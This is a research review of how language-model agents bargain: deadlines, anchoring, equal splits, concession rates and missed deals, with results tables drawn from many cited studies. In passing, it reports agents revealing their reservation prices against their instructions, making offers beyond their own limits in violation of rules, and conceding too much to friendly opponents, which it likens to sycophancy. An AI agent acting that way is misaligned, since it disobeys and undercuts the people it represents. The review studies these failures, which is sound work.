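| Time limit | Deals when agents heard the limit once | Deals when agents saw the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

Offers hardly changed when agents could see the time left. First offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides together in both conditions, more than twice the combined value of their outside options. But for offers of equal value to the recipient under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times higher when agents could see the time left.

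When the limit was 5 to 9 turns instead, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of its negotiations, and in all five failures an agent deliberately took its outside option. Agents told the time limit once exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so most had about as many turns as the pairs that almost always reached a deal. Sehgal and colleagues caution that the two kinds of limit differ in other ways. For example, a long message uses up more of a time limit but still counts as one turn.

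An agent that keeps refusing good offers until time runs out is not behaving as a patient bargainer would, though it can look like one. A patient bargainer, with a discount factor of 1, loses nothing by waiting for a better offer, but in the last round it would accept anything better than its outside option. If it had been tracking the time, it would also learn nothing from a countdown. The sharp rise in acceptance with the countdown therefore suggests that the agents were holding out because they had failed to take account of the deadline.

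### The simulated speaking delay

To imitate a spoken conversation, Sehgal and colleagues deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words a minute, in addition to the time the model took to generate it, and told the agents about this rule. GPT-5.1-chat-latest wrote about 93 words per message, which added 37 seconds of simulated speaking time. Speaking time accounted for more than four fifths of the average limit. Shorter messages would have given the agents more turns, but even agents that were shown the countdown shortened theirs by only 6%.

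When Sehgal and colleagues removed the delay, they had to shorten the time limits to make the task difficult again. The countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 1% to 84% at 30 seconds, and from 83% to 96% at 60 seconds. At 120 seconds and above, agents always or almost always reached a deal with or without the countdown. The delay therefore did not cause the countdown's effect. But the 4% figure applies to agents that talk at human speed. Two agents exchanging text without the delay would have closed nearly every deal within the same 240 to 360 seconds.

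### Reminders, urgency and keeping track of time

A countdown shows an agent how much time is left and also reminds it at every turn that a deadline exists. Sehgal and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In one follow-up, agents saw the original time limit at every turn, but not the time left. In another, agents had instructions to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each action. The baseline results had changed since the first experiment, so each follow-up in the table has its own comparison runs from May 2026. The figures are percentages of negotiations that ended in a deal.

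| Follow-up | Model | Limit stated once | Time left shown | Follow-up condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit repeated every turn | GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 68.0 | 47.3 |
| | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 | 23.0 | 6.7 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 28.0 | 16.3 |
| Instruction to track time | GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 70.3 | 55.7 |
| | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 35.3 | 14.3 |

Repeating the limit produced about a quarter of the countdown's benefit for GPT-4.1, a fifth for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and none for GPT-5-mini, so forgetting the deadline explains at most part of the problem.

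The instruction to track time had less consistent effects. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it had to estimate the time left than when it received the exact figure, so lacking that figure can't have been the only reason it was failing. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with the instruction, and much worse once the speaking delay was removed. Without the delay, it closed between 21% and 60% of negotiations with the instruction, depending on the time limit, compared with at least 95% without the instruction. The extra reasoning may have used up the available time, but Sehgal and colleagues did not establish the cause.

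When every turn began with a note that gave no numbers but said the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed even more deals than it did with the countdown. This fits the finding in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) that models can shorten their answers when a user sounds hurried. However, the note was the same on every turn, so an agent that accepts sooner because of it is following an instruction to hurry and may still have no estimate of how much time is left.

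### Which models ran out of time

Sehgal and colleagues tested ten model configurations in the original experiment. The countdown raised the deal rate in nine of them, but only five of the increases were statistically significant. The last three columns describe negotiations in which the agents were told the limit once.

| Model | Deals, limit stated once | Deals, time left shown | Messages per negotiation | Words per message | Reasoning tokens per message |
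|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 | 106 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 | 99 | 1,498 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 141 | 1,792 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 216 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% | 3.3 | 153 | 615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0% | 1.3% | 3.2 | 142 | 785 |
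| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0% | 0% | 2.9 | 208 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 49 | 2,555 |

The configurations that almost never reached a deal had time for only two or three messages. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B spent their time on private reasoning, so Sehgal and colleagues don't treat them as clean tests of whether a model follows the clock. They suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed because it was a weak negotiator in this task. Its long messages are another plausible cause, since a 208-word message takes 83 seconds to speak. The published turn-limit results don't show which explanation is right because they cover only GPT-5.1-chat-latest.

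The experiment has no human comparison group, so people told the limit only once might also have missed it. In experiments where people could follow the time, concessions increased and agreements clustered shortly before the deadline.

Newer agents can often look up the time. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), agents with a clock tool used it in 93.5% of cases when a user returned to an old conversation without mentioning the date. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set period and gave them all access to the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. Given 16 times as long for the same task, Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long. These tasks did not involve bargaining, where an agent also has to settle for an offer before time runs out. GPT-5.1-chat-latest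 failed to settle in time in two thirds of its negotiations, even with the countdown in view.

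## Opening offers and the pull toward an equal split

Average prices in negotiations between language model agents often fall near the middle of the bargaining range. Suppose Anna asks $200 for her bicycle, Ben offers $100, and they settle at $150, which gives each of them half of the surplus. The opening offers may have acted as anchors, with Anna and Ben moving at the same pace from openings equally far from the middle. They may instead both regard half as fair, or they may be equally patient bargainers who reached the equilibrium.

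Changing one feature of the negotiation can help show which explanation is right. An anchored price would rise if Anna asked $240 instead and Ben still offered $100. Meeting halfway between the offers, for example, would set the price at $170 and give Anna 70% of the surplus. Her higher offer would not change the price under a norm of splitting the surplus equally or in Rubinstein's equilibrium. If Ben becomes less patient, only the equilibrium predicts a higher price. If Anna and Ben learn each other's reservation prices, a fairness norm should bring the price closer to the midpoint between them, because both can now calculate it.

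Fairness and anchoring can also work together. Splitting the difference between two offers, as eBay users often do, seems fair but benefits whoever made the more extreme opening offer.

### Prices near a midpoint that neither agent knew

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra negotiate the price of an item. Each agent knew only its own reservation price, which was one of ten values from $1,000 to $1,900. The seller always opened. The prompts described each agent as strategic, aggressive, patient and rational, but gave no discount factor. They ran ten conversations for each of the 100 combinations of reservation prices.

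The agents traded in 91.8% of the negotiations where the buyer's reservation price was above the seller's, and in about 5% of those where it was below. They captured 92.7% of the possible gains from trade. Deng and colleagues compare this share with a theoretical limit of about 74%, which Liad Blumrosen and Yehonatan Mizrahi derived in 2016 for rational traders with private information. They caution that the two settings are not directly comparable.

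In the theory, traders with private information lose some deals because holding out is in their interest. Agents that keep conceding until they agree can exceed the theory's limit on completed deals, so exceeding it is not a sign of rational bargaining either.

By Deng and colleagues' measure, prices were above the midpoint between the two reservation prices by an average of 8.7% of the gap between them, so sellers took about 59% of the surplus. With reservation prices of $1,000 and $1,900, that means a price of about $1,528 instead of the midpoint of $1,450. Deng and colleagues conclude that moving first gave the seller no strong advantage, and they attribute this to the instruction to be patient.

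Neither agent knew the other's reservation price, so neither could have aimed for the midpoint. Individual deals may also have been much less even than the average. In two conversations that Deng and colleagues published, the seller's reservation price was $1,000, the buyer's was $1,100, and the seller opened at $2,000. One ended at $1,100, with no gain for the buyer, and the other at $1,000, with no gain for the seller. These prices average $1,050, the midpoint. Two examples with such a small gap between reservation prices cannot show how common lopsided deals were.

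### When both sides could calculate the midpoint

In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues told each agent both reservation prices. They kept the seller's at $1,000 and raised the buyer's from $1,000 to $2,900. They also wrote an impatient version of the prompts, in which the agents were busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price. The table gives averages for buyers with reservation prices of at least $2,000, where the results were fairly stable.

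| Prompt for both agents | Who knew both reservation prices | Seller's share of the surplus | Implied discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Both | 63% | 0.59 |
| Impatient | Both | 78% | 0.28 |
| Impatient | Only the buyer | About 50% | Not estimated |

The discount factors in the table are estimates, because the prompts didn't specify them. When two players have the same discount factor d, Rubinstein's formula gives the first proposer a share of 1/(1 + d). Deng and colleagues set this equal to the seller's average share and solved for d.

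The theory predicts the direction of the change correctly. The player who opens should get more when both players are impatient, and the seller's share was higher with the impatient prompts. The share also stayed roughly constant as the surplus grew, as the formula requires, but an agent that always asked for a fixed proportion would produce the same pattern.

The estimated factors are harder to believe. A factor of 0.59 means that a deal loses 41% of its value every round, which is strange for an agent told to be patient. Deng and colleagues had no independent measure of patience to check the estimates against, and they never made one side more patient than the other. Their impatient prompt may also have helped the seller even if neither agent discounted later deals. Both agents had permission to settle for a worse price, but the buyer received the first offer and so had the first chance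 to give in.

The results count against a strong equal-split norm in Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Such a norm should move the seller's share toward 50% when both agents can calculate the midpoint. With the patient prompts, the share was 59% when neither agent could calculate it and 63% when both could, though the two experiments covered different price ranges.

The split in the last row of the table is nearly even for a different reason. The seller still made the first offer, but it no longer knew how much the buyer could pay, and its advantage disappeared. Knowing the buyer's limit seems to have mattered more than making the first offer. Because the seller opened every negotiation, the experiment also can't show whether an advantage came from opening or from being the seller. In Liang and Xu's experiment, where either side could open, who opened made almost no difference to the split.

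### Raising the opening price

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) tested anchoring more directly with AgoraBench, their benchmark of nine simulated markets. In its simplest market, the seller of a camera opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another, and the buyer made the first offer in a third. The table shows the average final price for three buyers.

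| Buyer | Seller opened at $550 | Seller opened at $520 | Buyer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Raising the opening price by $30 raised the final price by $12.50 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, $14.80 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5.40 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the counteroffer had stayed the same, splitting the difference would have added $15. Oh and colleagues give no margins of error for these prices, so the smallest increase may be noise.

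They also conclude that buyers can gain by making the first offer, though this was true of only two of the three models. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid its highest average price when it made the first offer, perhaps because it offered too much.

A good first offer is of little use if an agent doesn't keep to it. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and returned to $480 before the deal closed. They report that such reversals were especially noticeable in smaller models. The lower offers could hardly have put much pressure on a seller who had already seen that the buyer would pay $480.

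A buyer whose price follows the seller's opening may be responding rationally. If the seller's cost is private, a high asking price may be a sign that the cost is high. An experiment in which the buyer knows that the high opening is only a tactic can help separate this inference from anchoring.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran such an experiment using 161 items from a dataset of Craigslist bargaining, with 322 negotiations in each of three conditions. In the baseline, the agents received no advice about opening offers. In the second condition, the seller had instructions to start above its target price. In the third, the buyer also knew about those instructions. The agents had target prices but no reservation prices. The table shows the average final price, converted from the published scores to a scale where 0% is the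 buyer's target and 100% is the seller's.

| Model in both roles | Baseline | High opening | High opening, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

Telling sellers to open high moved the price 26 to 44 percentage points toward their target. Warning buyers reversed about a sixth of that increase for GPT-4o and half for Qwen2.5-32B. Warned buyers had little reason to treat the high opening price as information about the item, so inference alone probably can't explain the remaining increase. But the sellers' instructions may also have made them bargain harder throughout the conversation, and the buyers had no firm limit to stop them from agreeing to higher prices.

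Reasoning models, which generate a long private chain of thought before they answer, did somewhat better as buyers. Against a Qwen2.5-32B seller, the high opening moved the price by 18 points when the buyer was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5, and by 29 points when the buyer was Qwen2.5-32B itself. A warning eliminated the effect on QwQ-32B. OpenAI's o1 paid less than GPT-4o in every condition, but without a warning, the high opening raised the price by about the same amount for both models. With a warning, the increase for o1 was half as large.

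An agent's account of a negotiation may not show that the agent was anchored. Takenami and colleagues compared buyers' answers to a satisfaction questionnaire across 50 pairs of conversations between GPT-4o agents. In 32 pairs, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the negotiation with the high opening, even though prices were higher in that condition. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyer treated a discount from a high asking price as a success.

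For newer models, the evidence is less direct. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, the payment in a buyer's opening offer correlated with the final payment at 0.69 when demand was high and 0.63 when it was low. For sellers' opening offers, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.48. Anchoring would produce such correlations, but so would anything that affects both the first offer and the last, such as the discount factors or a model's general tendency to concede. Liang and Xu did not vary the opening offers alone.

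Final prices also leave out negotiations that fail because of an extreme opening offer. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) reports that more aggressive first offers made agreement less likely but led to a better share when there was a deal. Some of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's conversations failed similarly, because one agent bargained so aggressively that the other walked away.

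### Splitting several issues down the middle

When price is the only issue, an equal split wastes nothing, because every dollar that one side gives up goes to the other. With several issues, splitting each one in the middle can leave both sides worse off than trading one issue for another. In Sehgal and colleagues' job negotiation, vacation was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,200 to the manager, and these values were reversed for the start date. If points change evenly between the options, meeting in the middle on both issues gives each side 2,600 points. If the candidate gets their preferred vacation and the manager gets their preferred start date, each receives 4,000.

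Researchers have done little to measure how often language model agents miss such trades by halving each issue. First offers in Sehgal and colleagues' experiment fell about a sixth short of the best possible total, but equal splitting isn't the only possible cause. A candidate who demands both the longest vacation and the latest start date gets 5,200 points and leaves the manager with none, and halving both issues produces the same total. To tell greed from equal splitting, researchers would have to examine how the agents settled each issue.

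In some of the two-issue games in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), the agents value the issues differently, and both can score above 0.5. Two agents that halved each issue would normally score 0.5 each, so if both scored higher, it would show that they had found a trade.

Liang and Xu's contracts also have two terms, quantity and payment. Sellers opened with a compromise on quantity, but the final quantities were usually much better. About 60% of orders from high-demand buyers and 70% from low-demand buyers were within 5% of the best quantity. Poor terms in otherwise profitable deals cost 2.9% of the possible surplus. Splitting the difference is less risky in these contracts than in a job negotiation, because the agents can choose the most valuable quantity and then divide the gain through the payment.

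### Fairness, instructions and identical opponents

Language models may have learned to meet in the middle from text written by people, who often recommend it. The best evidence is the sharp rise in acceptance at exactly half in the GLEE competition. The fairness appeals in the agents' messages seem less important. When Liang and Xu removed the messages and let agents exchange only numbers, buyers' average share changed from 53.5% to 54.8%. The share changed detectably for four of the nine models, moving toward buyers for two and toward sellers for the other two. This experiment doesn't rule out an influence from training text, since a model could learn from it to choose numbers in the middle as well as to write about fairness.

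Instructions can easily change the final price. In early versions of their experiment, Deng and colleagues found that agents tended to compromise on their own reservation prices, sometimes treating them as targets, so the prompts had to repeat that the limit was absolute. Gemini 1.0 Ultra may therefore have tended to meet the other side partway even when that meant accepting a loss. Yet replacing the patient prompts with impatient ones raised the seller's share from 63% to 78%, and Takenami and colleagues moved prices further with an instruction about the opening offer. Results from one prompt are thus a poor guide to what a model would do under another.

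Buyer and seller don't always split the surplus equally in self-play. Buyers' shares in Liang and Xu's self-play games ranged from 38% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Qwen3-Max. But self-play can produce an equal split when both copies bargain equally hard. As a buyer, Gemini-3-Pro got 54% against itself but 67% against the other two flagship models, and it opened those games by claiming most of the surplus. Equally hard bargaining may also explain why Gemini 1.0 Ultra's prices were near the midpoint, since Deng and colleagues tested it only against itself and told both copies to be aggressive.

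## Concessions and the decision to accept or refuse

After the opening offers, each side has to decide how far to move and when to stop. A concession path is the sequence of offers one side makes, from its first to its last. Suppose Anna opens by asking $200 for her bicycle, and Ben opens by offering $100 and then raises his offer by $10 every round. The table shows two paths Anna could take.

| Round | Ben's offer | Anna's price, small steps | Anna's price, large first step |
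|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| 1 | $110 | $190 | $150 |
| 2 | $120 | $180 | $140 |
| 3 | $130 | $170 | $130 (deal) |
| 4 | $140 | $160 | |
| 5 | $150 | $150 (deal) | |

Both paths end in a deal, but Anna gains $50 with small steps and only $30 with the large first step. The large step saves two rounds but costs her a fifth of the surplus. If she is patient, with a discount factor above about 0.77 per round, she should take the small steps, because $50 two rounds later is worth more to her than $30 now. The example assumes that Ben sticks to his $10 concessions whatever she does. He might instead answer a large concession with one of his own, or slow down because he expects her to go lower still.

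The same threshold determines whether Anna, on the slower path, should accept Ben's offer of $130 in round 3 or hold out for $150. She gives up part of the surplus if she accepts too early, but she may lose the deal if she refuses for too long. A researcher who counts only completed deals will notice when refusing too long lost a deal, but not when an agent accepted too early.

### Four small models and a house

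*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured concession paths in a simulated house sale. The seller's reservation price was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000, so they had $10,000 of surplus to divide. Both knew the asking price of $240,000 and what similar houses nearby had sold for. The researchers ran 100 self-play negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, and compared the models with people who had negotiated over the same house in a 2023 experiment. In one format the two sides wrote freely, and in the other they exchanged only numbers.

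To summarise a path, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer in round x = d + b·tanh(a·x − c)

Here d is the middle of the curve, b is half the distance that the offers travel, a is how abruptly they move, and c shifts the movement earlier or later. Their measure of "burstiness" multiplies a by b, after rescaling both to between 0 and 1, so it is high for an agent that moves far and fast. Their rigidity index is

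1 − 1.32 / (|a|·T)

where T is the number of rounds. The fraction 1.32/|a| is the length, in rounds, of the stretch in which the offers move fastest. An index near 1 means that the agent did most of its conceding in one short burst, and an index near 0 means that it conceded steadily throughout.

| Negotiators | Median deal, free text | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity | Median deal, offers only | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
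|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,000 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,000 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Removing free text changed the median price by at most $500. In the free-text format, burstiness was nearly the same for human and model sellers (0.47 to 0.51). It was lower for buyers, at 0.39 for humans and 0.18 to 0.29 for models.

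The formula Shah and colleagues use to score agents includes neither the size nor the timing of concessions, though they interpret the GPT-4.1-mini buyer's score of 0.008 as a sign of over-compliance. A buyer that raised its offer by $100 every round would score close to 0, and a seller that dropped its price by $9,000 in the second round and then held firm would score close to 1. The index therefore can't identify the large early concessions that give away surplus. The data also determine the curves only loosely, because each curve has four parameters and the average negotiation lasted only five or six rounds. Elsewhere the paper describes rigidity as a different quantity, the fraction of turns in which an agent repeats its offer or refuses to concede.

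The prices are easier to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini buyers typically closed at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept without a loss, and so took the entire surplus. With free text, o4-mini buyers got 87% of the surplus and GPT-4.1-nano buyers got 65%. Shah and colleagues describe the models' buyers as anchoring at $225,000 and call this "a failure to assert value", but this is arguably a misreading, because $225,000 is the best price for the buyer within the bargaining range.

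Only the sellers bargained badly. In the free-text format, sellers using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions, which conceded their whole bargaining range in one step. A deal at the reservation price of $225,000 leaves the seller no better off than no deal, but it still counts toward any measure of completed deals.

The comparison with people's opening offers is also doubtful. The paper defines an anchor both as the first offer and as the middle of the fitted curve. With free text, the median anchor was $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers. If these were first offers, the typical buyer would have opened above the typical seller's price, leaving nothing to negotiate. They are probably the middles of the curves, which are weak evidence of how people opened. The models' buyers may also have taken $225,000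 from their instructions, since the prompts Shah and colleagues published for a follow-up experiment gave the buyer exactly that target price.

### Opening high and then giving way

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament between five models and measured opening offers separately from concessions. They calculated a seller's opening aggressiveness by dividing its first price by its reservation price, and a buyer's by how far its first counteroffer undercut the seller's asking price. An agent's concession rate is the fraction of the gap between its current offer and its reservation price that it gives up per round. If Anna, a seller whose reservation price is $100, drops from $200 to $150, her rate for that round is 0.5. If she then drops to $140, it is 0.2. They calculated this rate only for negotiations that ended in a valid deal. They also measured "temporal patience", the average number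 of rounds.

The models had no special training for bargaining, only the coaching in their prompts. Each figure below is a model's average over all five opponents, in scenarios where a profitable deal was possible.

| Buyer | First counteroffer below asking price | Concession rate | Rounds | Share of surplus | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39% | 0.47 | 6.50 | 47.2% | 98.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 40% | 0.51 | 7.07 | 44.9% | 96.7% |
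| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 34% | 0.52 | 6.65 | 35.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 0.53 | 6.07 | 34.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 37% | 0.67 | 5.72 | 24.3% | 86.4% |

| Seller | First price ÷ reservation price | Concession rate | Rounds | Share of surplus | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 6.86 | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.06 | 0.43 | 7.06 | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 6.08 | 57.7% | 95.2% |
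| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.14 | 0.54 | 6.02 | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1.97 | 0.50 | 5.98 | 49.6% | 92.1% |

Among buyers, the more slowly a model conceded, the larger its share of the surplus, although five models are too few to establish a general relationship. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave up two thirds of its remaining room per round and ended with about a quarter of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of aggressiveness, but its first counteroffers were tougher than those of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3-0324. Its later concessions seem to explain its small share.

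Sellers show no such pattern. OpenAI's o3 conceded faster than any other seller and still got the most, because it started so high. At o3's average rate of concession, a seller that opens at 3.04 times its reservation price comes down to 1.92 times after one concession, about where DeepSeek-V3-0324 opened. A large early concession gives away surplus only to the extent that it moves the price within the bargaining range. In most of these scenarios the buyer could not have paid three times the seller's reservation price, so o3 lost nothing by dropping that price.

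The concession rate also leaves out the final decision to accept an offer, because it compares only an agent's own successive offers. An agent that holds its price for several rounds and then accepts a poor offer can therefore have a low rate.

Fast concessions did not bring buyers more deals. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest deal rate and the smallest share, while o3 conceded the least and closed the most deals. The concession rates exclude failed negotiations, so they can't explain why Gemini-2.5-Flash missed a profitable purchase in 13.6% of cases. Sellers showed a hint of the expected trade-off, as Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded the slowest and missed the most deals.

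Gemini-2.5-Flash, though, lost much more to bad terms than to missed deals. As a buyer, it averaged 21% of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero. Closing deals as often as o3, but on its own usual terms, would have raised that to about 24%. Getting o3's share in the deals it did close would have raised it to about 41%.

### What a high deal rate conceals

When two models bargain, one may do poorly because of its own mistakes or because its opponent is unusually tough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem with TERMS-Bench, in which every model negotiates a price with the same program. The program follows fixed rules to make, accept and refuse offers, and GPT-5.2 only puts its decisions into words. They tested 12 models that were among the strongest available at the time and, for comparison, the older GPT-4o-mini.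 Each model played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of the negotiations, no price could benefit both sides.

They also ran simple programs that gave up a fixed percentage of their remaining bargaining room with each offer. The table shows selected results for the negotiations where a profitable deal was possible.

| Agent | Deals | Share of surplus when a deal closed | Share counting missed deals as zero |
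|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Program conceding 1% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the deal rate barely distinguishes them. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which compromised quickly, got about half of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 got about 70%. GLM-5.1 missed 5% of the possible deals but still came second overall, because it got the best terms of any model.

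The program that conceded 1% per offer closed fewer deals than the one that conceded 30%, and it got a smaller share in the deals it closed. The opponent's willingness to accept depended partly on how quickly and rigidly the other side had bargained, so the results reflect that opponent's behavior as much as the effects of concession in general.

All 13 models also got a smaller share when the opponent's messages were informative, although the extra information should have helped them. Zhang and colleagues created pairs of opponents with the same pricing rules. In each pair, one opponent's messages accurately signalled whether it was conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, and the other's were noncommittal. The loss in share ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues conclude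 that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them behave erratically. The first effect would resemble sycophancy, although a drop in surplus does not by itself show its cause. The loss shrank for all 11 models that they retested with price data from real Amazon products.

Knowing more about the opponent did not reliably lead to better bargaining. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates of the opponent's reservation price, urgency and stance, but it got only 60% of the surplus. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 correctly calculated probabilities for these traits closed just 1% of the gap between its result and that of a near-optimal program. Liang and Xu's agents similarly made only partial use of the discount factors stated in their prompts.

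A high deal rate can also hide rule violations. GLM-5.1 committed a serious violation, such as an offer beyond its own reservation price, in 1.3% of its negotiations, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 2.1%. Few of these violations led to a deal that should not have happened. Qwen3.6-Plus was the only model to reach agreement when no price could benefit both sides, which it did once in 600 negotiations.

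### Missed agreements

GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench. Hard bargaining doesn't explain this, because in the deals it did close, it got 36% of the surplus, slightly less than the program that conceded 30% of its room with every offer. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with business costs and resale values, in which GPT-4o-mini refused profitable deals, walking away from 66% of the negotiations, and lost money on about a third of the deals it made.

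Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B had a similar problem in Bergemann and colleagues' setting. As a seller, it closed 80% of the possible deals with GPT-4.1 and 70% with o3-mini, but got only 33% and 25% of the surplus, respectively. The larger Qwen3-14B closed about 95% or more of its possible deals as a seller, on somewhat better terms. Training on another model's negotiations then made it hold out for more, and it missed over half of the possible deals.

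When reservation prices are private, agents can reasonably hold out for better terms and miss some deals as a result. They miss others because they lose track of time, as did the agents that Sehgal and colleagues tested under a time limit.

A negotiation can also fail because nobody makes the right offer. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of one model represent three groups, each with instructions to get the most points for its own group. In the main experiments, which used Qwen3-Next-80B, one representative publicly requested a plan, another chose the only plan to go to a vote, and all three voted. A single no gave every group its fallback payoff. The payoffs in one of the games show how an agreement fell through:

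| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Not mentioned | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting group would have lost nine points under the plan put to a vote, so its representative voted no and everyone received the fallback. The proposer ended up with 41 points, even though it knew all the payoffs and knew that it needed three yes votes. It could have had 57 points with a plan that nobody mentioned.

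In the final 60 games, the proposer, Qwen3-Next-80B, put a plan that benefited everyone to the vote 6 times. A second copy, which also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, did so 31 times. The voters never saw these counts, and none refused a deal that it should have accepted. They approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone, and the requesting representative vetoed all 83 plans that would have lowered its group's score.

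The proposer's task was a version of the ultimatum game, in which it only had to work out which plans the others would accept. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a random choice would have put such a plan to the vote about half the time. Without the counts, the model proposed such a plan in a tenth of the games. Ali points out that the improvement with the counts need not reflect better strategic reasoning, because a proposer could succeed by picking any plan with a count of three.

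An earlier experiment with GPT-4.1 produced similar failures. Its 12 games with conflicting interests each included exactly one plan that would benefit everyone. Each game had two versions, which gave 24 votes under each voting rule. Fifteen of the 24 offers passed when a majority was enough, all at one group's expense, and only two passed when the vote had to be unanimous. The two representatives who could make counteroffers before the final vote never suggested the plan that would have helped everyone. Researchers who saw only the failed votes might have concluded that the voters were stubborn.

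### Model, role and protocol

Language models concede early in some roles and settings but not in others. In the house sale, only the sellers conceded. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing, perhaps because they always posted the first price. Gemini-2.5-Flash was by far the weakest buyer there, but as a seller it did about as well as GPT-4.1.

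The information in a prompt can also affect which side gives way. In their follow-up experiment, Shah and colleagues varied each side's outside options and time pressure across six scenarios, and ran each scenario with and without a description of the house and recent local sale prices. GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios without this information, and between $230,000 and $233,800 with it. Two of the three local sales had been above $233,000, which may have given sellers a reason to hold out.

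Bargaining power had a weaker and less consistent effect. With the description included, GPT-4.1-mini sold for $232,500 whether it was desperate to sell or in no hurry. An o4-mini buyer with several alternatives and no time pressure paid $235,000, the most it was allowed to pay. GPT-4.1-mini buyers paid more when they were desperate ($233,800) than when they were not ($230,000), as theory predicts. But Shah and colleagues always changed time pressure and outside options together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of patience.

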